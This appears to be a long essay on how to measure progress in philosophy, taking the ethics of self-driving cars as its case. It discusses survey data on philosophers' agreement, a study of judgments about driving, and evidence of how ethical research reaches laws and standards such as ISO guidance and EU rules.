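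Even the agreed definition is unclear. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that it covers any combination of weapons and components that can together find and attack a target. A sensor could therefore count as part of such a weapon, and need a legal review, merely because it might supply data to it. Human Rights Watch was more positive in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

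The convention works by consensus, so the United States, Russia and others were able to block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded by repeating its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The drafters will have to decide whether a commander who chooses only the type of target, the place and the time has exercised such control.

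## What counts as progress in philosophy?

Philosophers gave "meaningful human control" a precise definition, but diplomats went on negotiating without it. This is a failure if progress means affecting treaties, but it could be an advance if progress means having a clearer idea of control. Philosophers have the same disagreement about philosophy as a whole. *Thinking about Progress* (Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, 2022) quotes Arthur Lovejoy's 1916 complaint that ideas in fashion in one generation are treated as errors in the next and return to fashion in a third.

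### No progress at all

In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, Dietrich (2011) argues that apart from some modern logic and vocabulary, philosophy is the same today as it was 3,000 years ago. He imagines Aristotle visiting a present-day university. Aristotle faints in a physics lecture after learning that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and that the same equations explain a falling apple and the moon's orbit. In a metaphysics class, he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to point out some errors.

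Dietrich accepts that scientists, like philosophers, rarely persuade their opponents. Einstein apparently died believing that quantum mechanics was wrong. But in science a younger generation adopts the better theory and the rival disappears. Nobody now defends Ptolemy's astronomy, but some philosophers still think Aristotle's theory of ethics is the best, and others think the same of Kant's or Mill's.

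Whether Aristotle could join the discussion is a poor test of progress in philosophy, because people can learn a lot about a topic that stays familiar. He could follow a seminar on killing and letting die, but he would have to answer arguments that nobody in Athens had made. Some theses have also lost nearly all their support. Many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. The belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. This result is small, but it refutes the claim that philosophy has made no progress at all.

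### Agreement on the truth

Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, thinks that philosophy obviously makes progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by convergence, or growing agreement, on the truth. He argues that philosophers have converged far less on their big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have on theirs.

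His main evidence is a 2009 survey of about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom about 47 per cent replied. Only one view, that there is an external world we can know about, had more than 80 per cent support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60 per cent.

Chalmers suggests a statistic that compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. A simple version for one question is

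A = 1 − D/E

Here D is the probability that two respondents picked at random gave different answers, and E is what that probability would be if everyone had guessed. A is 1 if everybody agrees and about 0 if the answers are as scattered as guesses. If 80 per cent choose one of two answers, D is 0.32 and E is 0.5, so A is 0.36. The table applies this formula to four of the survey's questions, leaving out people who gave some other answer.

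| Question | Main answers | Other | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should one switch the trolley to the track with one person? | Yes 68%, no 8% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Is there a god? | No 73%, yes 15% | 13% | 0.43 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 57%, no 27% | 16% | 0.13 |
| Which kind of moral theory is right? | Duty-based 26%, consequentialist 24%, virtue ethics 18% | 32% | 0.01 |

Philosophers agree fairly well about what to do in the switch version of the trolley problem, but they agree about moral theory hardly more than they would by chance. They can therefore agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reason for it.

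One survey measures agreement at one time. Measuring convergence would require similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, so Chalmers uses a rougher comparison. When he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Chalmers still thinks philosophers have made some progress. He suggests that, on an optimistic view, the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have risen by 10 to 20 per cent in two centuries.

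He attributes the difference mostly to method. A proof or an experiment starts from premises that are very hard to deny, while a philosophical argument nearly always has a premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. The case of the surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient is a serious problem for simple utilitarianism, but utilitarians can respond with a more sophisticated version of the theory. Arguments therefore tend to replace crude versions of a theory with refined ones without bringing the two sides to agreement.

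The best objection is that a discovery does not need everyone's agreement. Herman Cappelen compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin. Once one of them finds it, it has been found. Chalmers would reply that a community cannot collectively know something while its experts seriously disagree about it. The analogy works only if the finder can show that the coin is gold, and in philosophy the others may still deny it. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a related tension. Philosophers divide big questions into small technical ones, as if they relied on one another's findings, but many doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert.

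Chalmers' measure also ignores everyone outside the profession. *Public Philosophy and Philosophical Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2020) argues that the search for consensus among professionals has led people to overlook local agreement among everyone else. If a philosopher's argument helped a town settle a dispute, the measure would not count that as progress.

### Old questions and their successors

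Daniel Stoljar thinks the pessimists have failed to notice that the questions have changed. According to Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, he holds that there is progress if philosophers have answered their questions, or suitably related ones, in the past and can reasonably expect to answer more in the future. He calls this position reasonable optimism. Descartes asked how the mind relates to matter, which he thought of as whatever takes up space. Physicists have since abandoned that idea of matter, and today's mind-body problem relies on a different one. Stoljar argues that philosophers have solved Descartes' problem and now disagree about a later problem with the same name.

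Many old problems, on his account, consist of claims that cannot all be true, and philosophers solve them by finding out which to reject. One example comes from W. V. Quine's work on language:

- There are facts about what words mean.
- If there are such facts, speakers' behaviour settles all of them.
- If there are such facts, speakers' behaviour does not settle all of them.

Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language say a certain word whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit", and their behaviour could fit either. Stoljar thinks philosophers now generally reject the second claim, which solves the problem.

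Peter Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century, and that Stoljar misses this because he avoids historical evidence. Stoljar's approach also makes it easy to claim success, since anyone can describe an old question so narrowly that it looks solved. To rule this out, a historian would have to show that somebody answered the question and that people didn't just lose interest in it. Even a real answer may owe more to another subject than to philosophy, as in Descartes' case, where much of the credit belongs to physicists.

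Dellsén, Firing and colleagues (2024) add in *What Is Philosophical Progress?* that Stoljar gives as much credit for showing that a theory is false as for finding a true one. Finding a true theory is usually more useful, just as identifying the culprit usually helps a detective more than ruling out one suspect.

### Positions that survive examination

Beebee (2018) is much less confident that philosophers find the truth. In *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, she argues that philosophers know few of the substantive claims they make, partly because equally able and well-informed colleagues disagree with them and there is no agreed method for resolving these disagreements. Philosophers test theories against intuitions about cases, but their intuitions conflict. They also prefer theories that are simple and explain a lot, but they don't agree on how to weigh these virtues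 against each other or against common sense.

Beebee takes an example from a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis, in which two characters argue about whether holes are material objects. By the end, they agree that the theory is clear and economical but conflicts with common sense. They disagree only about whether its clarity and economy outweigh that conflict.

Beebee concludes that philosophy should have a more modest aim, taken from David Lewis, of finding out "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination". An equilibrium is a set of views that fit together. On this account, philosophers make progress by working out coherent positions, testing them and learning what each one commits its defenders to, even if they don't agree on which position to accept.

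But a position can be coherent and completely false. Dellsén, Firing and their colleagues point out that a wildly inaccurate theory of justice would not help anyone make society more just, however well it fitted its author's other opinions. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an overwhelming majority of philosophers said that philosophy aims at truth, knowledge or understanding. Stoljar also argues against Beebee in *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*.

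Beebee's view also makes it hard to see why anyone should defend a theory without grounds for thinking it true. *Philosophical Equilibrism, Rationality, and the Commitment Challenge* distinguishes three versions of this problem and argues that her account solves only one. Beebee's newer address, *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (2025), starts from the idea that a researcher's main job is to contribute works to the public domain, and argues that the researcher's own beliefs do not matter to this job. A lawyer can likewise improve a trial by presenting a strong case without being sure of it, although a trial, unlike philosophy, has a judge who decides.

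### New tools and wider topics

Brake thinks that pessimists are wrong to judge philosophy by a small core of big questions. They find no agreed answers to these questions and conclude that philosophy makes no progress. Brake blames the idea of a core for these doubts and for philosophy's failure to reach the general public, and wants philosophers to stop dividing questions into core and marginal ones. She argues that two other kinds of progress matter just as much as answering the big questions.

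One kind of progress is the creation of "philosophical devices", which improve people's ability to think about the world. For example, people can use Rawls's veil of ignorance on questions he never considered and without accepting his conclusions. Leben and Harsanyi both reasoned from behind a veil but reached different rules. A new concept can also be a device. Brake cites Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which includes the wrong of disbelieving people because of prejudice against them. Using this concept, people can recognize that police who dismiss a truthful witness because of her race wrong her as a source of knowledge, apart from any harm to the investigation. They can also ask whether doctors do the same to patients.

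The other kind of progress is broadening philosophy's topics to better match what matters. Brake cites Susan Moller Okin, who criticised Rawls for neglecting justice within the family. A theory of justice could be right about taxes and courts but incomplete if it left out how families divide work and money. On Brake's view, filling that gap is progress even if it settles none of the older disputes. Applied philosophy is therefore as important as the traditional core, since it studies what people owe one another in families, hospitals and workplaces.

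Brake still wants philosophy to reach true answers, and she expects a wider range of topics to help. The topics would attract a wider range of people, who should be better at noticing assumptions that a uniform group shares, and this would make philosophy more objective. She cites a 2006 study of mock juries by Samuel Sommers, in which racially mixed groups exchanged a wider range of information than all-white ones. Philosophers argue for years rather than hours, so the study only suggests that the same would happen in philosophy.

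The main objection to Brake's view is that it makes progress too easy. Dellsén and colleagues report that Brake counts new thought experiments as progress even if they never lead to better theories, and a pessimist can reply that thought experiments are "a dime a dozen". Brake could answer that most of them do not increase anybody's ability to think about the world, but then someone has to judge which ones do. A reasonable sign is that people other than the inventor use the thought experiment to ask or answer questions they couldn't before.

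Dellsén and colleagues object more generally to lists of many kinds of progress, including Chalmers' and Brake's. Suppose that one decade of research produces new methods and arguments, a second applies an existing theory to a new problem, and a third seems to produce nothing. If the list is open-ended, we can't say that the third decade made no progress, because it may have achieved something not yet on the list. If the list is complete, we can rule out the third decade but can't tell which of the other two achieved more. Anyone deciding which project to fund, or comparing philosophy with biology, needs to know that.

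A list still lets us say that one decade achieved more than another if it did at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. Option B was better than option C in this way in the three-option crash. But most periods of research compare more like options A and B, each better than the other in some respects and worse in others.

### Putting people in a position to understand

Dellsén and colleagues propose that philosophy makes progress on a subject to the extent that research puts people in a position to understand it better. They take understanding something to mean having an accurate and comprehensive picture of what it depends on and what depends on it.

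Gettier's result is an example. On the old theory, whether someone knows something depends only on whether it is true, whether they believe it, and whether they are justified. His cases showed that it depends on something else too, which allowed a more accurate picture of knowledge. A complete theory of knowledge would have been greater progress of the same kind. A distinction can also improve understanding, because it replaces one item in the picture with two that may depend on different things. New questions and tools usually only promote progress, by leading someone to publish something that improves understanding. Brake, by contrast, treats a good tool as progress in its own right.

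The phrase "in a position to" is there because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexander Bird. Dr N. publishes a discovery in an obscure field, and within a few years everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Later, Professor O. finds the paper through an index and uses it in research that many people read. It would be odd to say that science lost the discovery and then regained it, since the paper was in the library all along. Dellsén and colleagues therefore judge progress by what is publicly available, not by what philosophers currently believe. They also think progress should benefit the public. If a few philosophers worked out what parents owe their children and told nobody, only their own children might benefit.

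This account does not require anyone to have a justified belief, so expert disagreement does not by itself rule out progress. But Dellsén and colleagues concede that disagreement can reduce progress. If the experts are split fairly evenly and outsiders have no realistic way to tell who is right, outsiders are hardly in a position to understand more, even if one group has the correct theory. The survey's result on moral theories comes close to this situation.

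The account is difficult to apply because judging whether a new picture is more accurate requires knowing how things really are, which is usually what philosophers disagree about. Dellsén and colleagues accept that it may be unclear whether a given episode was progress, and claim only to have said what progress would be. Part of their complaint about lists also applies to their own measure. They acknowledge that accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, as when one theory covers a lot roughly and another covers a little exactly, but they do not say how to weigh one against the other.

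### Progress in philosophy, in morals and in people's lives

A society can become morally better without philosophers' help. Dietrich argues that activists and political leaders changed public attitudes about slavery and then the law, and that philosophers had to catch up. He allows a few exceptions, such as Mill on women's rights and Locke on individual liberty. Almost all philosophers now agree that slavery is wrong, but Dietrich says that no two of them would explain why in the same way. If he is right, the end of legal slavery was great moral progress but little progress in philosophy.

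In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, argues that societies make moral progress by solving problems, not by approaching a final moral truth. Medicine improves in a similar way, since doctors can recognise a cure without knowing what perfect health would be. Kitcher's examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. In each, people complained about how others treated them, and those in power long dismissed the complaint. To judge whether a complaint is justified, Kitcher asks what people would conclude in a discussion that included everyone affected, used the best available information and required participants to care about one another's interests.

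Slaveholders would also have said that abolition caused them problems. Kitcher can answer that their complaint would not survive such a discussion, but his rules for the discussion are themselves moral standards that have to be defended. Philosophers can help defend them. They can also help people state complaints that others have dismissed, as Fricker's concept does.

Practical benefit, such as fewer injuries or cheaper travel, is a third thing that people call progress. It can come without the other two, since a better tyre saves lives whatever its inventor thinks about ethics. It can even come with a moral loss, if a new machine reduces the total number of deaths but leaves poor districts more dangerous than before. Conversely, abolishing slavery would have been moral progress even if it had made a country poorer.

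A single case, such as self-driving cars, can pass some of the following tests and fail others.

1. Have philosophers answered a question that they were asking at the start, as opposed to dropping it?
2. Do more specialists accept the same answer than before, and for similar reasons?
3. Has criticism eliminated a position that people seriously held, or shown what defenders of a surviving one have to accept?
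4. Do people other than its inventor use a new concept or method to handle questions that they could not handle before?
5. Can an outsider use public sources to give a more accurate account of what the answer depends on, even where experts disagree?
6. Has a rule or practice changed in a way that meets a justified complaint from the people it affects?
7. Are people safer or otherwise better off than they would have been without the change?
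8. Would that change have come just as soon without the philosophers?

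## By those measures, has philosophy advanced here?

Many of the first philosophers to write about self-driving cars asked whom a car should hit if it could not avoid hitting someone. They still have no answer that most of them accept. The German Ethics Commission could not agree on when the number of victims should matter, while ISO's experts advised designers to spare the larger group.

Philosophers have answered the narrower and almost equally old question of whether designers should program a car to copy the verdict from a trolley case. Critics and defenders of trolley cases now agree that designers should not, because a real car has to act on probabilities. The main question has also changed, from whom to hit to how to divide risk before anyone knows whether there will be a crash. Stoljar would count an answer to this later question as progress, but philosophers still disagree about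 whether to use maximin or one of its rivals.

Criticism has eliminated some positions. Leben, for example, gave up the rule that would have had a car choose at random between hitting one person and hitting five. Other positions survive, but their drawbacks are easier to see, such as the extra deaths that maximin can cause and the unequal risks that can come from minimising total harm. Rawls and Harsanyi had already argued about drawbacks of this kind, but worked cases with figures let a lawmaker see how much each principle requires.

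### Do philosophers agree more than they did?

The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 both asked philosophers whether to switch the trolley to the track with one person. The first two columns of figures compare answers from leading departments in the two years. The other two show how people who took both surveys answered each time.

| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
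|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 68% | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Don't switch | 8% | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| Other | 24% | 22% | 19% | 22% |

Agreement in the departments fell from a little over 0.6 to a little under 0.5 on the previous chapter's statistic A, which is 1 when everyone agrees. Among the people who answered both times, the shift towards not switching was the largest on any of the 30 questions.

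Much of this change may come from the order of the questions. The 2020 survey added the footbridge case, and some philosophers saw it before the trolley case. Of the philosophers who would not push the man, a third also refused to switch the trolley if they saw the footbridge first, and a sixth if they saw it second. Judging by the breakdown of all the answers, about 77 per cent of philosophers who took a side would switch if the footbridge came first, and about 89 per cent if the trolley did. The second figure is close to the 90 per cent of 2009, although the 2020 survey covered a wider group of departments.

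Philosophers probably agree about as much as before, and their answers depend partly on what they have just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also describe this effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist*. On moral theory, philosophers in the leading departments were split almost evenly in both 2009 and 2020. Between those surveys, the press took up self-driving cars and the trolley problem, but the attention brought no measurable convergence on that problem or on moral theory.

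### What 274 philosophers thought of a school run

A study of ordinary driving gave a more hopeful result. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested a theory that people judge conduct by the agent's character and intentions, whether the action follows the rules, and its consequences. They recruited philosophers through a mailing list and through department heads in the United States and Canada. After they excluded 32 people who had given the same rating to every item in a set, 274 remained, all with at least a master's degree in philosophy.

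Each participant read two short stories about human drivers. In one, a parent is late taking a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and then either gets the child to school on time or has a minor accident. Each participant read one of the eight versions. The other story had the same structure but was about a man driving his mother's cat to an animal hospital. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

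Obeying the traffic rule raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. These factors also reinforced each other. In the school story, stopping at the light raised a caring parent's rating from 4.6 to 7.8, but raised an abusive parent's only from 2.9 to 4.7.

Pflanzer and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort the participants into virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians. They expected deontologists to give more weight to the deed, utilitarians to the consequences and virtue ethicists to the agent, but they detected no such difference. Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, said in NC State's announcement that whatever the participants' school of thought, "they all reached the same conclusions".

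The data do not support a claim that strong. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, so fewer than five of them read each version of a story. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between deontologists and utilitarians only if the effect of stopping at the light differed between them by about 2.6 points, which is as large as the average effect itself. The study would probably have missed the difference even if deontologists had cared twice as much about the rule as utilitarians did.

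The sorting was also crude. Participants rated how much it mattered to them whether people caused happiness or suffering, respected certain duties, had good intentions, and so on. The 159 people classed as virtue ethicists gave high ratings to nearly everything. On average, they rated duties higher than the deontologists did, and happiness and suffering higher than the utilitarians did. Many of them may have thought that all three considerations matter. In that case, the researchers were mostly comparing people who give high ratings with people who don't.

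Even a perfect comparison would show only that people with different theories reached the same verdict. The school story could hardly distinguish between the theories. A utilitarian objects to speeding through a yellow light because it endangers others, a deontologist because it breaks a rule that everyone relies on, and a virtue ethicist because it is impatient. To find out whether they agree on principles, researchers would need cases in which the principles conflict, such as a car's choice between the option with the lowest total risk and the one that better protects the pedestrian. Pflanzer and colleagues also report more variation within the three groups than between them, so philosophers who held the same theory disagreed with one another.

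Other limits make the result hard to apply to cars. The cat story explained almost none of the variation in ratings, so the findings rest mainly on the school run. A car has no good or bad character, though its errand might be more or less urgent. Participants also knew how each journey ended, while a car can act only on what might happen. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that readers of written stories tend to give more duty-based answers than people in virtual reality. NC State's earlier announcement, *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’*, described seven scenarios in virtual reality and a plan to recruit thousands of people. That would be a much better test, especially if the theories implied different judgments in some of the scenarios.

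### What ethics learned from cars

Philosophers can understand a subject better without agreeing about it. Self-driving cars have led them to ask more precise questions in three areas. The first is risk, where many principles that give a clear answer when death is certain give none when there is only a small chance of it.

Another lesson is that a designer chooses a policy, not a single act. As Himmelreich wrote in The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, "Algorithms become policy". He later used the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, which he described as one of the most dangerous ordinary manoeuvres in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich 2020). Suppose that one such turn in ten million injures somebody. A driver can ignore that risk, but a fleet of 100,000 cars that each make 20 of these turns a day will injure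 someone every five days on average. The cars could go round the block instead, but this would add about a minute per turn, or about 19 years of travel time for each injury prevented.

Philosophers had thought about policies of this kind before there were self-driving cars. Nyholm points out that Frances Kamm imagined a preprogrammed ambulance in 1996. Its makers had to decide whether it should always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never do so. With self-driving cars, companies have to answer a question that used to be an occasional thought experiment.

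The third area is who should decide. Himmelreich argues that even a correct moral theory would not settle whether the fleet should turn left, because people also value making their own choices, including some mistaken ones. Surveys cannot settle it either, because they only measure disagreement. He wants the debate to address three concerns from political philosophy: reasonable people disagree, individuals should keep some control over their lives, and whoever makes a rule needs the authority to make it. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, for instance, a private company would have no right to regulate it.

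One of Himmelreich's suggestions is to let passengers set some driving parameters. This works for a passenger who wants to go round the block, since the delay mostly affects that passenger, but it works badly for one who wants to dart through small gaps, because the oncoming drivers share the danger and had no say. A regulator would therefore have to sort the settings by who bears the risk before letting passengers control any of them.

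Philosophers have mostly applied existing ideas from general ethics to self-driving cars, rather than drawing new ideas from the debate. Himmelreich extends the argument to the ethics of artificial intelligence and asks how companies' ethical principles reflect the variety of values in society, but the ideas, such as reasonable disagreement, come from Rawls. Nyholm concludes that ethicists should combine several approaches because no single one captures everything that matters in a crash. He also reports Nassim JafariNaimi's criticism that principles which solve tidy scenarios may fail in real situations, where people are uncertain and consequences spread widely.

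Königs's argument would have the widest implications. If people's reactions to trolley cases don't reflect real moral differences, philosophers should trust such reactions less throughout ethics, not only in debates about cars. But Königs takes this point from research on trolley cases and applies it to cars. It is hard to find a general moral theory that anyone has revised because of self-driving cars.

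Engineers may have more to teach here. In the Munich simulations, minimising average risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the mixture of principles. If that holds in realistic traffic, total safety and fairness to pedestrians conflict less often than the philosophical debate suggests. The Munich planner is also the best example of non-philosophers using philosophers' ideas in their own work.

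Outsiders can also get a more accurate picture from public sources now. A lawmaker who read only the magazine articles of 2012 and 2013 might have thought that the main problem was the case of a bus on a bridge. That lawmaker could now learn that the probability at which a car brakes and the speed at which it passes a parked van affect far more people. Crash investigators and engineers supplied much of this knowledge. Experts remain split on how to weigh a pedestrian's risk against a passenger's, and an outsider has no easy way to tell who is right.

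### How could anyone measure uptake?

One source of evidence that a philosophical conclusion has reached a law, standard or product is the set of more than 6,000 short case studies that universities submitted to the British government's Research Excellence Framework (REF) in 2021. The REF assesses universities partly by the effects of their research outside academia. These include any "effect on, change or benefit to" the economy, public policy or quality of life, according to the definition quoted by UKRI (2023), the national research funder.

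One of them, the University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, describes the work of Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Winfield helped organise a workshop for two research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, which led to a set of principles for robotics. The university says these principles prompted the working group behind BS 8611, a 2016 British standard that it describes as the world's first on robot ethics. Winfield also proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, and a federation of trade unions made this one of its principles for artificial intelligence.

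The route is plausible, and each step is documented. But the university submitted the case under engineering, as it did its case study on self-driving vehicles, *Getting us ready for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. Counting only philosophy submissions would miss both, and counting every case about ethics would credit philosophers with some engineers' work. One of the listed effects is that a robotics company mentioned an IEEE ethics initiative in a statement on its website, which shows little more than that the company knew of the initiative.

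Philosophers at Oxford submitted eight cases of their own, which appear in REF 2021's *Impact case study database*. In one of them, the university credits Julian Savulescu with helping to bring about assisted dying laws in two Australian states. Savulescu gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in Victoria, and its final report cited his work repeatedly. But the research concerned whether doctors may relieve the suffering of people who refuse food and drink, which is a different practice from the one the states legalised, so the citations are weaker evidence of his influence on the laws than the university's account suggests.

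People outside the exercise cannot easily check how convincing the assessors found a particular case. Universities write the case studies themselves, and the funders do not publish individual scores, as the University of Birmingham's *REF impact case studies* (2024) explains. Universities also have no reason to submit research that changed nothing, so the collection cannot show how often ethicists' advice fails.

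The recommendations on self-driving vehicles from Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation acknowledge expert contributions from John McDermid, a safety engineer, and Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist, neither of whom is a philosopher.

| Indicator | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | The ban on weighing lives by personal features | Lawmakers reached a conclusion that some philosophers had defended | Where the lawmakers got it |
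| Citation in an official report | The German Ethics Commission's reference to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin | The drafters knew the work | That it changed anyone's mind |
| Method in a standard | Kant's test in ISO 39003 | A philosophical method reached engineers | That any company changed a design |
| Named advisers | The British paper on self-driving vehicles | Who had a chance to influence the text | Which sentences they influenced |
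| Impact case study | Winfield's work on robot ethics | A claimed route from research to rule, with documents | How it compares with failures, or what would have happened otherwise |

Several indicators together are better evidence of influence than one. A researcher who found a rule, a citation in the drafting papers and an earlier draft without the rule would have a strong case. For the German ban on personal features, the public documents contain the rule and some citations, but the citations concern other questions.

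The uptake of a new rule counts more as progress when the rule addresses a justified complaint. A pedestrian who learned that a company ranked its passengers above everyone else would have such a complaint, and the EU's 2022 regulation addresses it. The rule would probably hold up in the kind of discussion Kitcher describes, since most passengers are also pedestrians. No comparable rule addresses the complaint of a resident of a poor district who suspects that cars drive less carefully there, a worry Himmelreich raised in 2018.

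### Would it have happened anyway?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but there is no public evidence that any philosopher's argument contributed to this. The sceptic's case also extends beyond safety. Germany's constitutional court had rejected weighing lives long before the ethics commission met, and engineers, without any visible help from ethicists, ranked "do no harm" first in the system that stops fighter jets from crashing into the ground. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* likewise argues that the people who build self-driving cars want to avoid collisions and have little interest in who might die in one.

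The goal of avoiding collisions does not determine who bears the risk that remains. In the Munich tests, the "selfish" planner was nearly as safe overall as the ethical one, but much worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Either planner could meet every ordinary safety target. To choose between them, someone has to ask a moral question, although that person need not be a philosopher.

Philosophy is more likely to have influenced the rule protecting people outside the car than the ban on personal features, which follows more directly from the court's judgment. The rule's German nickname, the "Mercedes rule", is a clue to how it came about. The headlines Nyholm collects from the height of the trolley craze include one from 2016 about Mercedes planning to let its cars kill pedestrians in difficult situations. Philosophers' puzzles probably made journalists curious, a company representative answered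 their questions, the answer caused offence and lawmakers ruled out the option. If so, philosophers contributed mainly by prompting the discussion that led to the rule, rather than by arguing for it. Confirming this would require the drafting records or interviews with the officials who wrote the text.

Lawmakers sometimes go ahead without philosophers. In *The Trolley Problem, Autonomous Cars and the Road Traffic and Roads Bill*, Marc Ó Cathasaigh, an Irish legislator, complains that a 2021 bill would write definitions into law without the ethical or philosophical examination they needed. One would define "driving" to include "monitoring, overseeing and supervising" a vehicle while it moves by itself. On its face, this makes the person in the seat a driver even when the software is in control, whereas Britain's 2024 act shields that person from most driving offences. The Irish bill suggests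 that legislators can write rules without ethicists, but not that they will reach the same rules.

### Easy rules, false theories and good publicity

Another objection is that governments have adopted only the easy part. Current sensors cannot reliably detect age or status, so a ban on using these traits requires almost nothing of manufacturers. This objection is largely right, although the ban was not trivial, since on age it goes against both Leben and most visitors to the Moral Machine. No law addresses the hard questions, such as how many extra passenger deaths would be too many to accept to spare a pedestrian.

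Adoption is also no evidence of truth. Savulescu's own university calls one of the two conclusions in its case study controversial, and a philosopher who rejects that conclusion will not change their mind because a parliament cited it. ISO adopted guidance that contradicts itself. If lawmakers had chosen the opposite rule and put passengers first, that would also have counted as uptake. The best reply is that uptake is meant to measure whether anybody used the work, not whether it is true, and a separate argument has to show that the work deserved to be used. That argument is fairly strong for the rule on people outside the car, and it rests on fairness to the people put at risk, not on how many governments agree.

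Finally, ethics can serve as publicity. Universities that need impact and companies that need trust both gain from a story in which philosophers have taught cars to act ethically. A press release claimed that all schools of thought "reached the same conclusions", which overstates the statistical results. John Harris, whose criticism Nyholm summarises, worries about a related shortcut, in which quick reactions to cartoon-like pictures replace slow legal and moral deliberation about life and death.

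The Mercedes episode suggests that publicity can matter, because a company that talks about ethics in public can be held to what it said. An ethical commitment can be tested by asking whether it would force anyone to do something expensive. A manufacturer can certify itself against ISO's standard without changing its braking threshold, but the EU's 2022 rules bar it from selling a fully automated car that ranks pedestrians below passengers. If its planner does that, engineers have to rewrite the cost function.
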